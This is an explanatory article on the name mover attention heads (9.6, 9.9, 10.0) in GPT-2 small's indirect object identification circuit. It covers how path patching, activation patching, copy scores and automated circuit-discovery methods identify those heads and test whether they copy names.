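# Name mover heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying the indirect object

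## What is the task, and what must one know about GPT-2 small to follow the explanation?

Name mover heads are components of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They copy a person's name from earlier in a sentence into the model's prediction of the next word. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified three of them while working out how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Attention heads carry information from one word of a text to another, and the explanation involves 26 of the model's 144. The name movers perform the last step. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the field's aim to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

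### The task and its prompts

The opening clause of the example sentence introduces two people, and the main clause names one of them again as the person giving something to the other. The repeated name is the subject (S). The other name, which occurs once and is the correct continuation, is the indirect object (IO). Researchers call the task indirect object identification. Much of the explanation depends on where in the prompt each head is active, so four positions have labels: IO is "Mary", S1 is the first "John", S2 is the second "John", and END is the final "to", where the model makes its prediction.

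Wang and colleagues chose it because it is a natural piece of English that a short rule nevertheless solves:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

A network could also arrive at "Mary" in other ways, for instance by always choosing the first name, but that shortcut would be right for only half of the prompts. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates and filled them with random names from a list of 100 English first names, and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. In 13 of the templates, the subject gives something to the indirect object, or intends to. In the other two, the pair have a long argument and the subject then says something to the indirect object. Each template has two versions, which differ in the order of the first two names. The ABBA version puts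 the indirect object first, as in the Mary and John example, and the BABA version puts the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to").

### From tokens to logits

GPT-2 reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. A common name with the space before it is usually a single token. A demonstration for TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, uses a close variant of the example, in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk. This prompt is 16 tokens long, one for each word and one for the comma, and the model gives " Mary" a probability of 70%. All the names, places and objects in the 15 templates are also single tokens, so S2, for example, is at the same position in every prompt with the same template and name order.

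GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four models in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. It has 124 million parameters (the paper gives 117 million, a figure OpenAI later corrected). Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it only to predict the next token, with no specific training on indirect objects. The training text came from about 8 million web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts.

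GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers. For each token in the prompt, it keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position. Each layer contains 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs both read from the residual stream and add their results back to it. After the last layer, the vector at END is the sum of its starting vector and everything the heads and MLPs have added at that position, so it makes sense to ask how much a single head contributed to an answer. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own but lets later heads use what earlier heads have added.

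The model turns the final vector into a prediction using the unembedding matrix W_U, which contains one vector of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit, or raw score, is the dot product of its vector with the residual stream at END. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Layer normalisation complicates this picture a little. Before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights, because it is the same transformation for every input. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so one head's contribution to a logit depends on what the other components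 have written, and the contributions add up exactly only if one holds the divisor fixed.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. The task requires this because "Mary" appears near the start of the prompt and the model makes its prediction at the end. Wang and colleagues therefore built their explanation from heads and left the MLPs in place throughout. The MLPs still matter, because removing the first one makes the model prefer the subject's name to the indirect object's. Removing any other single MLP does little harm, but removing all eleven others together also makes the model prefer the subject's name.

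### What an attention head computes

Write xⱼ for the residual stream at position j, as the head receives it. At position i, the head adds to the residual stream the vector

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where the sum runs over position i and all positions before it. The weights Aᵢⱼ make up the attention pattern, which the head computes from two further matrices:

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

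(Both formulas leave out bias terms and a constant that scales the scores.)

The second formula determines which positions the head attends to. The matrix W_Q turns the vector at the current position into a query, and W_K turns the vector at each candidate position into a key. A larger dot product between the query and a key gives that key's position a larger share of attention, and the softmax makes the current position's shares add up to one. A head "attends from END to IO" when the weight in row END and column IO of its attention pattern is large.

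What the head writes depends on the other two matrices, W_V and W_O. W_V compresses the 768 numbers at the attended position into 64, and W_O expands those 64 into a vector of 768. Their product, W_OV = W_O W_V, is the OV matrix. If a head put all of its attention at END on "Mary", it would add W_OV x_Mary to the residual stream at END. Whether this helped the answer "Mary" would depend on how well that vector aligned with the row for "Mary" in the unembedding matrix.

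Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves are separable, in that choosing which position to read from does not affect what the head reads there or how it writes it. They illustrate this with a thought experiment: if a transformer without MLPs is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. For the name movers, this means that two claims need separate evidence: that the heads attend to the right name, and that they copy whichever name they attend to.

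An earlier head can therefore influence a later one in three ways. It can change the later head's queries or keys, changing where that head attends, or it can change the values, changing what that head passes on.

### Logit difference and the model's performance

The standard measure of success on the task is the logit difference, the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the S name at END. In terms of the final residual stream it is

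logit difference = (W_U[IO] − W_U[S]) · x_END

with x_END taken after layer normalisation. A positive value means that the model prefers the correct name to the repeated one.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than its alternatives when the measures disagree. A component that raises both names' logits equally, perhaps because it detects that some name should come next, leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure isolates the choice between the two people. It is also nearly linear in the components' outputs. A head that always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the rest of the model is doing. Its effect on the probability of "Mary" varies, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. They warn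 that the logit difference can also grow because the wrong answer has become less likely, with no gain for the right one. An intervention that simply damages the model can therefore look helpful, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

Across 100,000 prompts from the templates, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. The model ranked IO above S on 99.3% of them. To see what 3.56 amounts to, divide the softmax probability of one name by that of the other. The normalising total cancels, which leaves

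P(IO) / P(S) = e^(logit difference) = e^3.56 ≈ 35

or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the indirect object. Because 3.56 is an average of logit differences, 35 is strictly the geometric mean of the odds across prompts, and individual prompts fall on both sides of it.

The model's mean probability for IO was 49%, so neither figure means that it nearly always predicts the right name outright. On a prompt with exactly that probability and odds of 35 to 1, S would get about 1.4%, and the remaining half would go to other words. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) applied a stricter test, counting an answer as correct only if the model's top continuation was the IO name. GPT-2 small passed on 79.7% of their 300 prompts. They present this as agreeing with the original result, but Wang and colleagues reported no such accuracy, and their 99.3% concerns only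 the choice between the two names. Most of the failures came from prompts in which the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255, possibly because "the keys to" is so often followed by a house or a car. Wang and colleagues' circuit explains the model's preference for one name over the other, and the model can fail the stricter test while still having that preference.

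The preference is easy to reproduce. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random training seed. On new prompts made from 12 templates and 149 names, each of the six models preferred the correct name 98.9% to 99.8% of the time.

### ABC prompts and mean ablation

To find out what a head contributes, one must remove its contribution. The obvious method is zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, likely, they say, because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant offset, in which case zeroing it disturbs them in ways unrelated to the task.

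They replaced it with mean ablation, which sets a head's output to its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies among the reference prompts and keeps what they have in common, so the choice of prompts determines which information the ablation removes.

Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts, which come from the same templates as the task prompts but contain three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the three-step rule has no repeated name to discard and the sentence has no single right answer. An average over ordinary task prompts would blur the identity of the names, but because every such prompt repeats a name, a head that signals the repetition would still signal it after the ablation. The researchers also averaged separately for each template, because the tenth token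 might be a name in one template and a verb in another, and a mean across templates would mix different grammatical roles.

A head that writes "Mary" at END in the running example would favour a different name on each ABC prompt from the same template, so its average output would favour names in general but no particular one. After mean ablation, the head's output still indicates that a name comes next, but no longer which name.

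ABC prompts are also used in path patching, the technique that first identified the name movers. There, activations from ABC prompts replace what a head sends along a chosen path. In both uses, swapping in activations from another prompt reveals only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts, a limit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe for all experiments of this type. For example, a component that recognises that "gave a drink to" calls for a recipient does the same work on both kinds of prompt, so the comparison doesn't detect it.

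### The circuit's heads

In this literature, a circuit is a subset of a model's components responsible for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues define theirs as a set of pairs, each made up of a head and a token position, so a head may belong to the circuit at END but not at S2. A prompt of 16 tokens has 144 × 16 = 2,304 pairs, and the circuit includes about 1.1% of them. To run the circuit by itself, they mean-ablate all the other pairs. The faithfulness score compares the resulting logit difference with the full model's.

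The 26 heads fall into seven classes, listed below roughly in the order in which information passes through them. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, both numbered from zero, and S1+1 is the token right after S1 ("went" in the example). Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 fit their classes loosely because they also attend to other tokens, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy".

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role in the circuit |
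|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | Copy information about the subject from S1 to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Give the same signal by attending to S1+1, using what the previous token heads wrote there |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Attend to S2 and steer the name movers' attention away from the subject |
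| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Attend to IO and raise that name's logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Attend to IO and lower that name's logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | Take over part of the name movers' work when those are removed |

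## How did path patching single out heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0?

Wang and colleagues began by looking for heads that affect the logits directly, so they found the name movers, which perform the circuit's last step, before the rest of the circuit. They developed a technique called path patching, which replaces a head's output along chosen paths with its output on an ABC prompt and measures the change in the logit difference. When they patched the direct path to the logits from each of the model's 144 heads, only 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference.

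### Why the search started at the logits

A head can raise the logit difference directly, by adding a vector to the residual stream that the unembedding matrix converts into a higher logit for "Mary". It can also do so indirectly, by changing what later heads do. The S-inhibition head 8.6, for example, changes where the name movers attend. Replacing a head's output and recomputing the rest of the model measures both effects together, so 8.6 and 9.9 can look alike.

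Wang and colleagues found it easiest to begin at the logits and work backwards. At the start, the logits are the only internal quantities whose meaning is clear, since each is the score of a particular token. The output of a head in layer 3 is hard to interpret until one knows which later heads use it, and for what. Once the researchers had found the heads that write to the logits, they looked for the heads that influence those, and repeated this until they reached the first layers.

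### The algorithm

Path patching uses two prompts: an original, which is an ordinary task prompt such as the one about Mary and John, and its ABC counterpart. The researcher also chooses a sender, which is the head under test, and a receiver, which is the part of the model that the sender may influence. In the search for name movers, the sender was each of the 144 heads in turn, at END, and the receiver was the final residual stream at END. The procedure for one sender is:

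1. Run the model on the ABC prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store the outputs again.
3. Run it on the original prompt once more, but give the sender its output from step 1 and hold the other 143 heads at their outputs from step 2. Recompute the MLPs and the layer normalisation as usual. Save the resulting value of the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, set the receiver to the saved value, and read the logit difference.

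The head's effect is the average change:

effect(h) = mean over prompts of [logit difference after patching h − original logit difference]

Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A large negative value means the head helped the model prefer the right name, because the ABC prompt contains no information about Mary and John.

The fourth run only has to convert the saved vector into logits when the receiver is the final residual stream. If the receiver is earlier in the model, such as a name mover's query, the run also has to compute how the change affects the name mover and everything after it. Wang and colleagues used earlier receivers in the later stages of the search.

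### Which paths the procedure leaves open

The third run holds all the other heads fixed, so the sender's new output can reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Head 9.9 has three MLPs after it, in layers 9, 10 and 11. Its output can pass through or bypass each one, giving 2³ = 8 possible paths. Head 10.0 has four paths, and a head in layer 11 has two. Freezing the other heads blocks paths through the 24 heads in layers 10 and 11, which could otherwise respond to 9.9. Patching the sender only at END is enough, because only heads move information between positions and the others are frozen.

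Freezing the heads also kept the backup name mover heads from responding during the scan and hiding some of the effect, a benefit the researchers recognized only later.

The term "direct effect" is slightly loose here because the paths through later MLPs are left open. A head could have a large direct effect without writing any name, if a later MLP turned its output into one. The scan also replaces a head's whole output, which depends on both where the head attends and what it copies from there, so a large effect does not show which of the two the ABC prompt disrupted.

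### The scan of all 144 heads

Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect on the logit difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 made it fall sharply, while patching either of the negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, made it rise sharply. These findings don't depend on the exact effect sizes, which Wang and colleagues plot but do not list.

The model depends heavily on the S-inhibition heads, but they do not stand out in this scan because they act through the name movers' queries, and the scan blocks that path.

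### A cheaper method: direct logit attribution

Because the final residual stream is a sum, one can also measure a head's direct contribution without a second prompt. Take the vector that head h adds at END and project it onto the difference between the two names' unembedding vectors:

contribution(h) = (W_U[IO] − W_U[S]) · h_END / σ

Here σ is the divisor from the final layer normalisation, held at its value from the original run, and W_U includes the normalisation's other steps. This method is called direct logit attribution. One run of the model gives the contributions of all 144 heads, whereas path patching needs at least one extra run for each head.

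The two methods should roughly agree on this task. If one ignores the MLPs and holds σ fixed, patching changes the logit difference by

(W_U[IO] − W_U[S]) · (h_ABC − h_END) / σ

where h_ABC is the head's output on the ABC prompt. That output concerns three unrelated names, so on average it should favour neither "Mary" nor "John", and its part of the product should be close to zero. What remains is the head's contribution with the sign reversed. The methods diverge when an MLP transforms what the head has written, or when the patch changes the divisor.

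After the scan, Wang and colleagues projected each name mover's output onto the vectors for IO and S separately, which shows whether a head promotes "Mary" or suppresses "John". They left out the divisor, so their values are not on the same scale as real logits. They had tried several approximations of it, but these were complicated and gave similar results.

Direct logit attribution works only for the last step because it needs a direction whose meaning is already known. The unembedding matrix provides one for each token, but nothing comparable exists for a name mover's query, so the rest of the search required path patching.

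### Path patching as a general test

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths through a network. A hypothesis in their framework names the paths from input to output that matter for a behaviour. To test it, they rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a residual stream:

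y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

It has four paths, and giving each one a separate input produces

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Changing x₃ alone now affects only the path that runs through both layers. The scan for name movers is a special case that feeds the ABC prompt to paths that pass through the sender head at END and no later head, and the original prompt to all other paths.

The two papers look for opposite results, however. Wang and colleagues patched a path that might matter and looked for a large change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues patch all the paths that a hypothesis treats as unimportant and check that little changes. They compare the average size of the change with the size when every path receives the other prompt:

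proportion explained = 1 − (average change from patching the unimportant paths) / (average change from patching all paths)

They tried this on induction heads in a two-layer model. A simple version of the standard account explained 28.2% of these heads' effect on the model's loss, and adding more paths raised the figure to 73.5%. A hypothesis can therefore include the right heads but leave out much of the information that passes between them.

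Their measure averages the absolute change on each prompt, while the scan averages signed changes. A head that helped on half of the prompts and did equal harm on the other half would have an average effect of zero in the scan. Wang and colleagues could therefore have missed other heads, but this cancellation could not have produced the large average effects of the five they found.

### How the corruption and the metric change the result

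Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much such findings depend on the details of the experiment. They used activation patching, an older and simpler technique that runs the model on a corrupted prompt, restores one head's output from the original prompt, and lets everything after that head respond. It therefore measures direct and indirect effects together. They averaged over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

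They corrupted the prompts either by replacing a name with another name or by adding random noise to the name's embedding, the vector that initially represents the token in the model. In one set of experiments they changed only S2. When they used replacement, S2 became the IO name, so Mary gave the drink and "John" was the right answer. In the other set they changed S1 and IO, using unrelated names for the replacement. They compared three metrics: the logit difference, the probability of the IO name, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from the original one.

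| Corruption | Metric | Name movers found, S2 changed | Negative heads found, S2 changed | Name movers found, S1 and IO changed | Negative heads found, S1 and IO changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 9.9 | 10.7 | 9.9 | None |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |
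| Noise | Logit difference | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | None | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |
| Noise | KL divergence | None | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |

The results depended most on which names were changed. With S2 changed, none of the six combinations of corruption and metric detected 9.6 or 10.0, and two also missed 9.9. With S1 and IO changed, five of the six detected all three name movers, and none flagged any head other than the name movers and their negative counterparts.

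The results differ because the corruptions remove different information. When only S2 changes, "Mary" is still in the prompt, but the model lacks the information it needs to choose between the names. Restoring one S-inhibition head redirects several name movers at once, while restoring one name mover recovers only that head's share, so these experiments detected 7.9 and 8.6 every time. When S1 and IO change to unrelated names, "Mary" is no longer in the prompt. Redirecting the name movers to the right position would make them copy the wrong name, so the heads that stand out are those whose own restored output contains "Mary".

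Head 9.9 passes the threshold in settings where 9.6 and 10.0 do not, which suggests that it has the largest effect of the three. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the full circuit had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection. But for the name movers, simple activation patching gives the same result as path patching if the experimenter removes the names and measures the logit difference.

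Probability is a poor metric for finding negative heads because it cannot fall below zero. With S2 replaced, the average probability of the original IO name was only 0.03, so restoring a negative head could lower it by at most 0.03. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected, so head 11.10, which lowered it by 0.022, was missed. ABC prompts make the problem worse because they reduce the probability of the original name to about 0.0005. Zhang and Nanda found that with these prompts, probability misses both negative heads, while the logit difference still detects them. If Wang and colleagues had measured probability in a similar experiment, they might well have reported name movers and no opposing heads.

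Zhang and Nanda also doubt that noise is a good way to corrupt prompts, because it gives the model inputs unlike those in its training data. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to IO. With noise on S2, they gave 0.26 to IO and 0.21 to S1, whereas replacing S2 kept their usual attention pattern but swapped the two names' roles. On two of the three metrics, noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing names and measuring the logit difference, which is close to what the original scan did.

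An experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on a different task shows how a well-matched second prompt can exclude heads that only detect what kind of token is present. They gave GPT-2 small prompts like "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, and doing the same to head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. Replacing each head's output with its output from a prompt with a different number left the rate at 88.0% and 88.3%, respectively. The two heads seem to detect that a number is present, whichever number it is, so noise disrupts them but a different number does not. ABC prompts replace names with other names, so they have the same advantage in the search for name movers.

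### Which name movers automated searches recover

Wang and colleagues chose each step of their search by hand. Several groups have since automated the process, and most of them use this circuit as a test case.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced the ACDC algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It treats the model as a graph whose edges connect each component's output to the inputs of later components. Working backwards from the output, it tries replacing each edge's value with the one from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold τ, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge. This resembles path patching repeated thousands of times, except that each test runs on the model without the edges already deleted.

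ACDC kept nine heads when run on 50 prompts from one of the original templates, with ABC prompts as the corruption and a threshold of τ = 0.0575. All were in the 26-head circuit, and they included name movers but neither negative head. With the threshold lowered to 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. Both negative heads then appeared, but so did heads outside the circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

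When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference instead, it never found the negative heads at any threshold. Zhang and Nanda found the logit difference the most reliable way to detect these heads, but they counted large effects in either direction, whereas ACDC checks only whether removing an edge lowers the score. Removing a negative head's edge raises the score, so the edge always qualifies for removal. KL divergence, by contrast, penalises any departure from the full model's output, including too much confidence in "Mary".

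Conmy and colleagues also scored how well ACDC recovers the circuit's edges over a range of thresholds, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5. With ABC prompts, ACDC scored 0.869 using KL divergence and 0.589 using the logit difference. Replacing activations with zeros reduced these scores to 0.539 and 0.447.

Edge attribution patching is much faster than ACDC. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), attribution patching, the method it extends, needs only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, give the score for an edge from component u to component v as

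s(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

where x_u and x′_u are u's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, L is the metric, and the gradient shows how sensitive L is to the input of v. Suppose that u is a head, v is the final residual stream and L is the logit difference. With the layer-normalisation divisor held fixed, the gradient is then (W_U[IO] − W_U[S]) / σ, and the score is the head's direct logit attribution minus its value on the corrupted prompt. For this last step, the automated method and the cheap manual one are nearly the same calculation.

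Seth and colleagues ran six search methods on GPT-2 small and compared each method's 15 top-scoring components with 15 heads from the published circuit. Edge attribution patching and its variant EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, each recovered nine of the 15. Another variant recovered ten. Most of the heads these three methods selected were name movers or S-inhibition heads. IBCircuit, which trains a mask over the model's components, recovered five, and ACDC recovered two. ACDC's circuit also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. Seth and colleagues attribute this to their protocol, which fits ACDC's variable-size set of edges into a fixed budget of components, rather than to the search itself.

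The sixth method, contextual decomposition, recovered none. But when its inventors, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, applied it to the same task in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), its first iteration returned name movers 9.9, 10.0 and 9.6 at END, along with both negative heads and three backup name movers. The two tests differed in what the method could select. Hsu and colleagues partly followed the original analysis in deciding which token positions to search. Seth and colleagues ranked heads and MLPs together, and MLPs filled 12 of the 15 places. The published circuit lists only heads because its discoverers left the MLPs in place, so any method that ranks MLPs highly will score badly against it.

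Other methods also recover parts of the circuit. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes a search based on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features. The search recovered both 10.7 and 11.10, which the paper presents as an advantage over ACDC. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar et al., 2024) describes edge pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. The heads it found matched those in the published circuit slightly better than ACDC's did.

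Bhaskar and colleagues nevertheless advise against treating overlap with a manual circuit as the goal, because researchers who build these circuits test one ablation at a time and can miss interactions between components. Redundancy is another reason for caution. In an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, so any set containing a majority reproduces it. The name movers do similar work, so a search that favours small circuits can drop one with little effect on the result.

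Circuits of very different sizes can perform the task. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), Haider, Rizwan and colleagues removed 76.4% of GPT-2's heads, and the circuit with the remaining 34 of 144 heads scored 95.8% accuracy. In their comparison, edge pruning kept 82 heads and reached 95.2%. Edge attribution patching kept 116 heads and scored zero, although it was among the best methods in tests by Seth and colleagues.

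Researchers have also begun to use language models as agents that carry out interpretability research, but this circuit is a compromised test of those agents because they may repeat what they learned about it in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5, asked about the circuit, names 9.6 and 9.9 as the primary name movers. The answer wrongly credits the finding to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, and it describes 10.7 as suppressing the subject's name, when the head lowers the logit of the indirect object. An agent's agreement with the original scan therefore adds little evidence unless its experiments support the result independently.

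## What shows that these heads copy the name they attend to?

Path patching showed that the model's preference for "Mary" depends on what heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 write at END, but not whether they write the name itself or something a later MLP turns into a name. Wang and colleagues proposed that each head attends to the correct name and copies whatever it attends to, and they tested the copying in two ways. The first compares a head's attention with its output on real prompts. The second, the copy score, uses the head's weights to calculate what it would write if it attended only to a name.

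### Attention and output on the same prompt

On the task prompts, the three heads gave IO an average of 0.59 of their attention from END, close to the 0.58 that Zhang and Nanda measured later. If the heads copy, then the more attention one of them gives a name, the more strongly it should write in that name's direction. Wang and colleagues measured the writing by projecting the head's output onto the name's unembedding vector. By the attention formula, this projection is a weighted sum over positions:

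W_U[N] · h_END = Σⱼ A_END,ⱼ gⱼ(N), where gⱼ(N) = W_U[N] · W_OV xⱼ

The gain gⱼ(N) is the amount the head would add to the score of name N if it put all its attention on position j. In a copying head, the gain is large and positive when position j holds N, and small otherwise.

Suppose a hypothetical head has a gain of 10 for "Mary" and 6 for "John". In this example, attending to one name doesn't affect the other's score, and the remaining tokens add nothing to either. If the head's attention is 0.8 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", it adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the score for "Mary" and 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 to the score for "John". The table shows the effect of changing only the attention.

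| Attention to "Mary" | Attention to "John" | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Added to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.8 | −3.8 |

In a plot of each name's score against the attention it receives, the points for "Mary" lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 10, and those for "John" lie on a line with a slope of 6. The line would be flat for a head that wrote the same vector wherever it attended, and it would slope downward for a head that suppressed names.

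Wang and colleagues made this plot for IO and S with 500 samples. For S, they summed the attention on S1 and S2, because the name occurs at both positions and the head can copy it from either. The correlation between attention and output was above 0.81. Even a head that copies perfectly could have a correlation below 1, because gains may differ between names, as they do in the example. A name's gain can also change from prompt to prompt, since xⱼ includes whatever earlier layers have added at that position.

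The plot distinguishes IO from S, but Wang and colleagues give a single lower bound for the correlation rather than one for each name. If the bound describes both sets of points together, it could overstate the relationship. The heads attend much more to IO than to S, so the IO points lie mostly to the right. If the IO points were also higher for some unrelated reason, the two clusters together would produce a strong correlation even if attention and output were unrelated within each one. Strong separate correlations for IO and S would rule this out.

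A correlation also cannot show that attending to the name causes the output. By layer 9, earlier heads could have copied information about "Mary" to positions other than the IO token. A head could then read the name from one of those positions on the same prompts where it happens to attend strongly to IO. To rule this out, one has to fix the head's attention on the name and calculate what it writes.

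### The copy score

The copy score does this with the following steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and take the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply that vector by the head's OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if all its attention were on the name.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. (Wang and colleagues mention the unembedding first, but the model applies the normalisation first.)
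4. Check whether the same name is among the five tokens with the highest scores.

The copy score is the share of names that pass. Over 1,000 samples, all three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Five tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would include the right name about 0.01% of the time. A head that promoted the same five names whatever it attended to would score about 5% on names drawn evenly from a list of 100. A score above 95% therefore means that the output depends on which name the head attends to. If the average head scores anywhere near 20%, that is also far above chance, which suggests that the name movers are not the only heads able to copy names.

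For the negative name mover heads, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, so the top five tokens were the five whose logits the head would lower the most. The negative heads scored 98% on this version of the test, compared with 12% for an average head. They resemble the name movers in their attention and in how their output varies with it, but they write in the opposite direction.

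### What the copy score leaves out

The score is calculated as if a head's attention to a name were 1, although the real average for IO is 0.59. Lowering the attention to 0.59 does not change which tokens that position promotes most, because attention multiplies everything the head reads from a position by the same number. A more serious problem is that the score omits what the head reads from other positions with the remaining 0.41. The projections from real prompts include this because they use the head's actual output, so the two tests partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

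The vector in step 1 also differs from what the heads receive. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a study of the negative head 10.7, treats the output of the first MLP as the model's effective embedding of a token. But 9.6 and 9.9 read the residual stream eight layers later, and 10.0 nine layers later. The copy score would be misleading if those layers changed how the stream represents the name or added something the heads rely on.

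*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from the weights. It compares the directions in which each head of GPT-2 small writes with the directions that later heads' value matrices read. None of the 20 strongest links runs to a name mover from another head with a known role in the task. This fits the idea that the name movers read the name's own token rather than something another circuit head has written to that position. The evidence is weak because many weaker links could add up and the comparison covers only heads, not MLPs.

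The copy score also doesn't measure the size of a head's output. The top-five test uses only the order of the tokens, and step 3 normalises the head's output on its own, so multiplying or dividing the OV matrix by 100 would leave the score almost unchanged. When the model runs, the divisor used in normalisation depends on the whole residual stream, so a head with a perfect copy score could have almost no effect on the prediction if its output is small.

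*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formula that makes the role of magnitude explicit. When a model chooses between two answers, a head's direct contribution to the difference between their logits is at most

m · ‖W_OV Δv‖ · ‖w‖ / ρ

where m is the attention the head gives to the relevant positions, and Δv is the difference between what those positions contain under one answer and under the other. The vector w is the difference between the answers' unembedding vectors, adjusted for the final normalisation, and ρ is the scale of the final residual stream. The copy score tests only the direction of the head's output, while the bound depends on its length, on the attention and on ρ.

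The same work describes a case where the distinction matters. In a Qwen model that has to infer a label from examples in its prompt, about ninety heads help read off the answer. It takes 14 of them to account for half of the model's switch from one label to the other, and 46 to account for 80%. The work attributes this to each head's low gain rather than to any failure of individual heads to distinguish the labels.

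### What interventions add

Unlike the copy score, path patching gives evidence of magnitude. The large drops for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 show that their output is strong enough to affect the model's prediction. However, path patching does not test the copying separately from the attention.

Patching only the name movers' values at the IO position would isolate the copying, because it would leave their attention unchanged. Wang and colleagues chose not to study the values further because the OV matrices already appeared to copy their input. The evidence that the heads copy is therefore the copy score combined with the other results.

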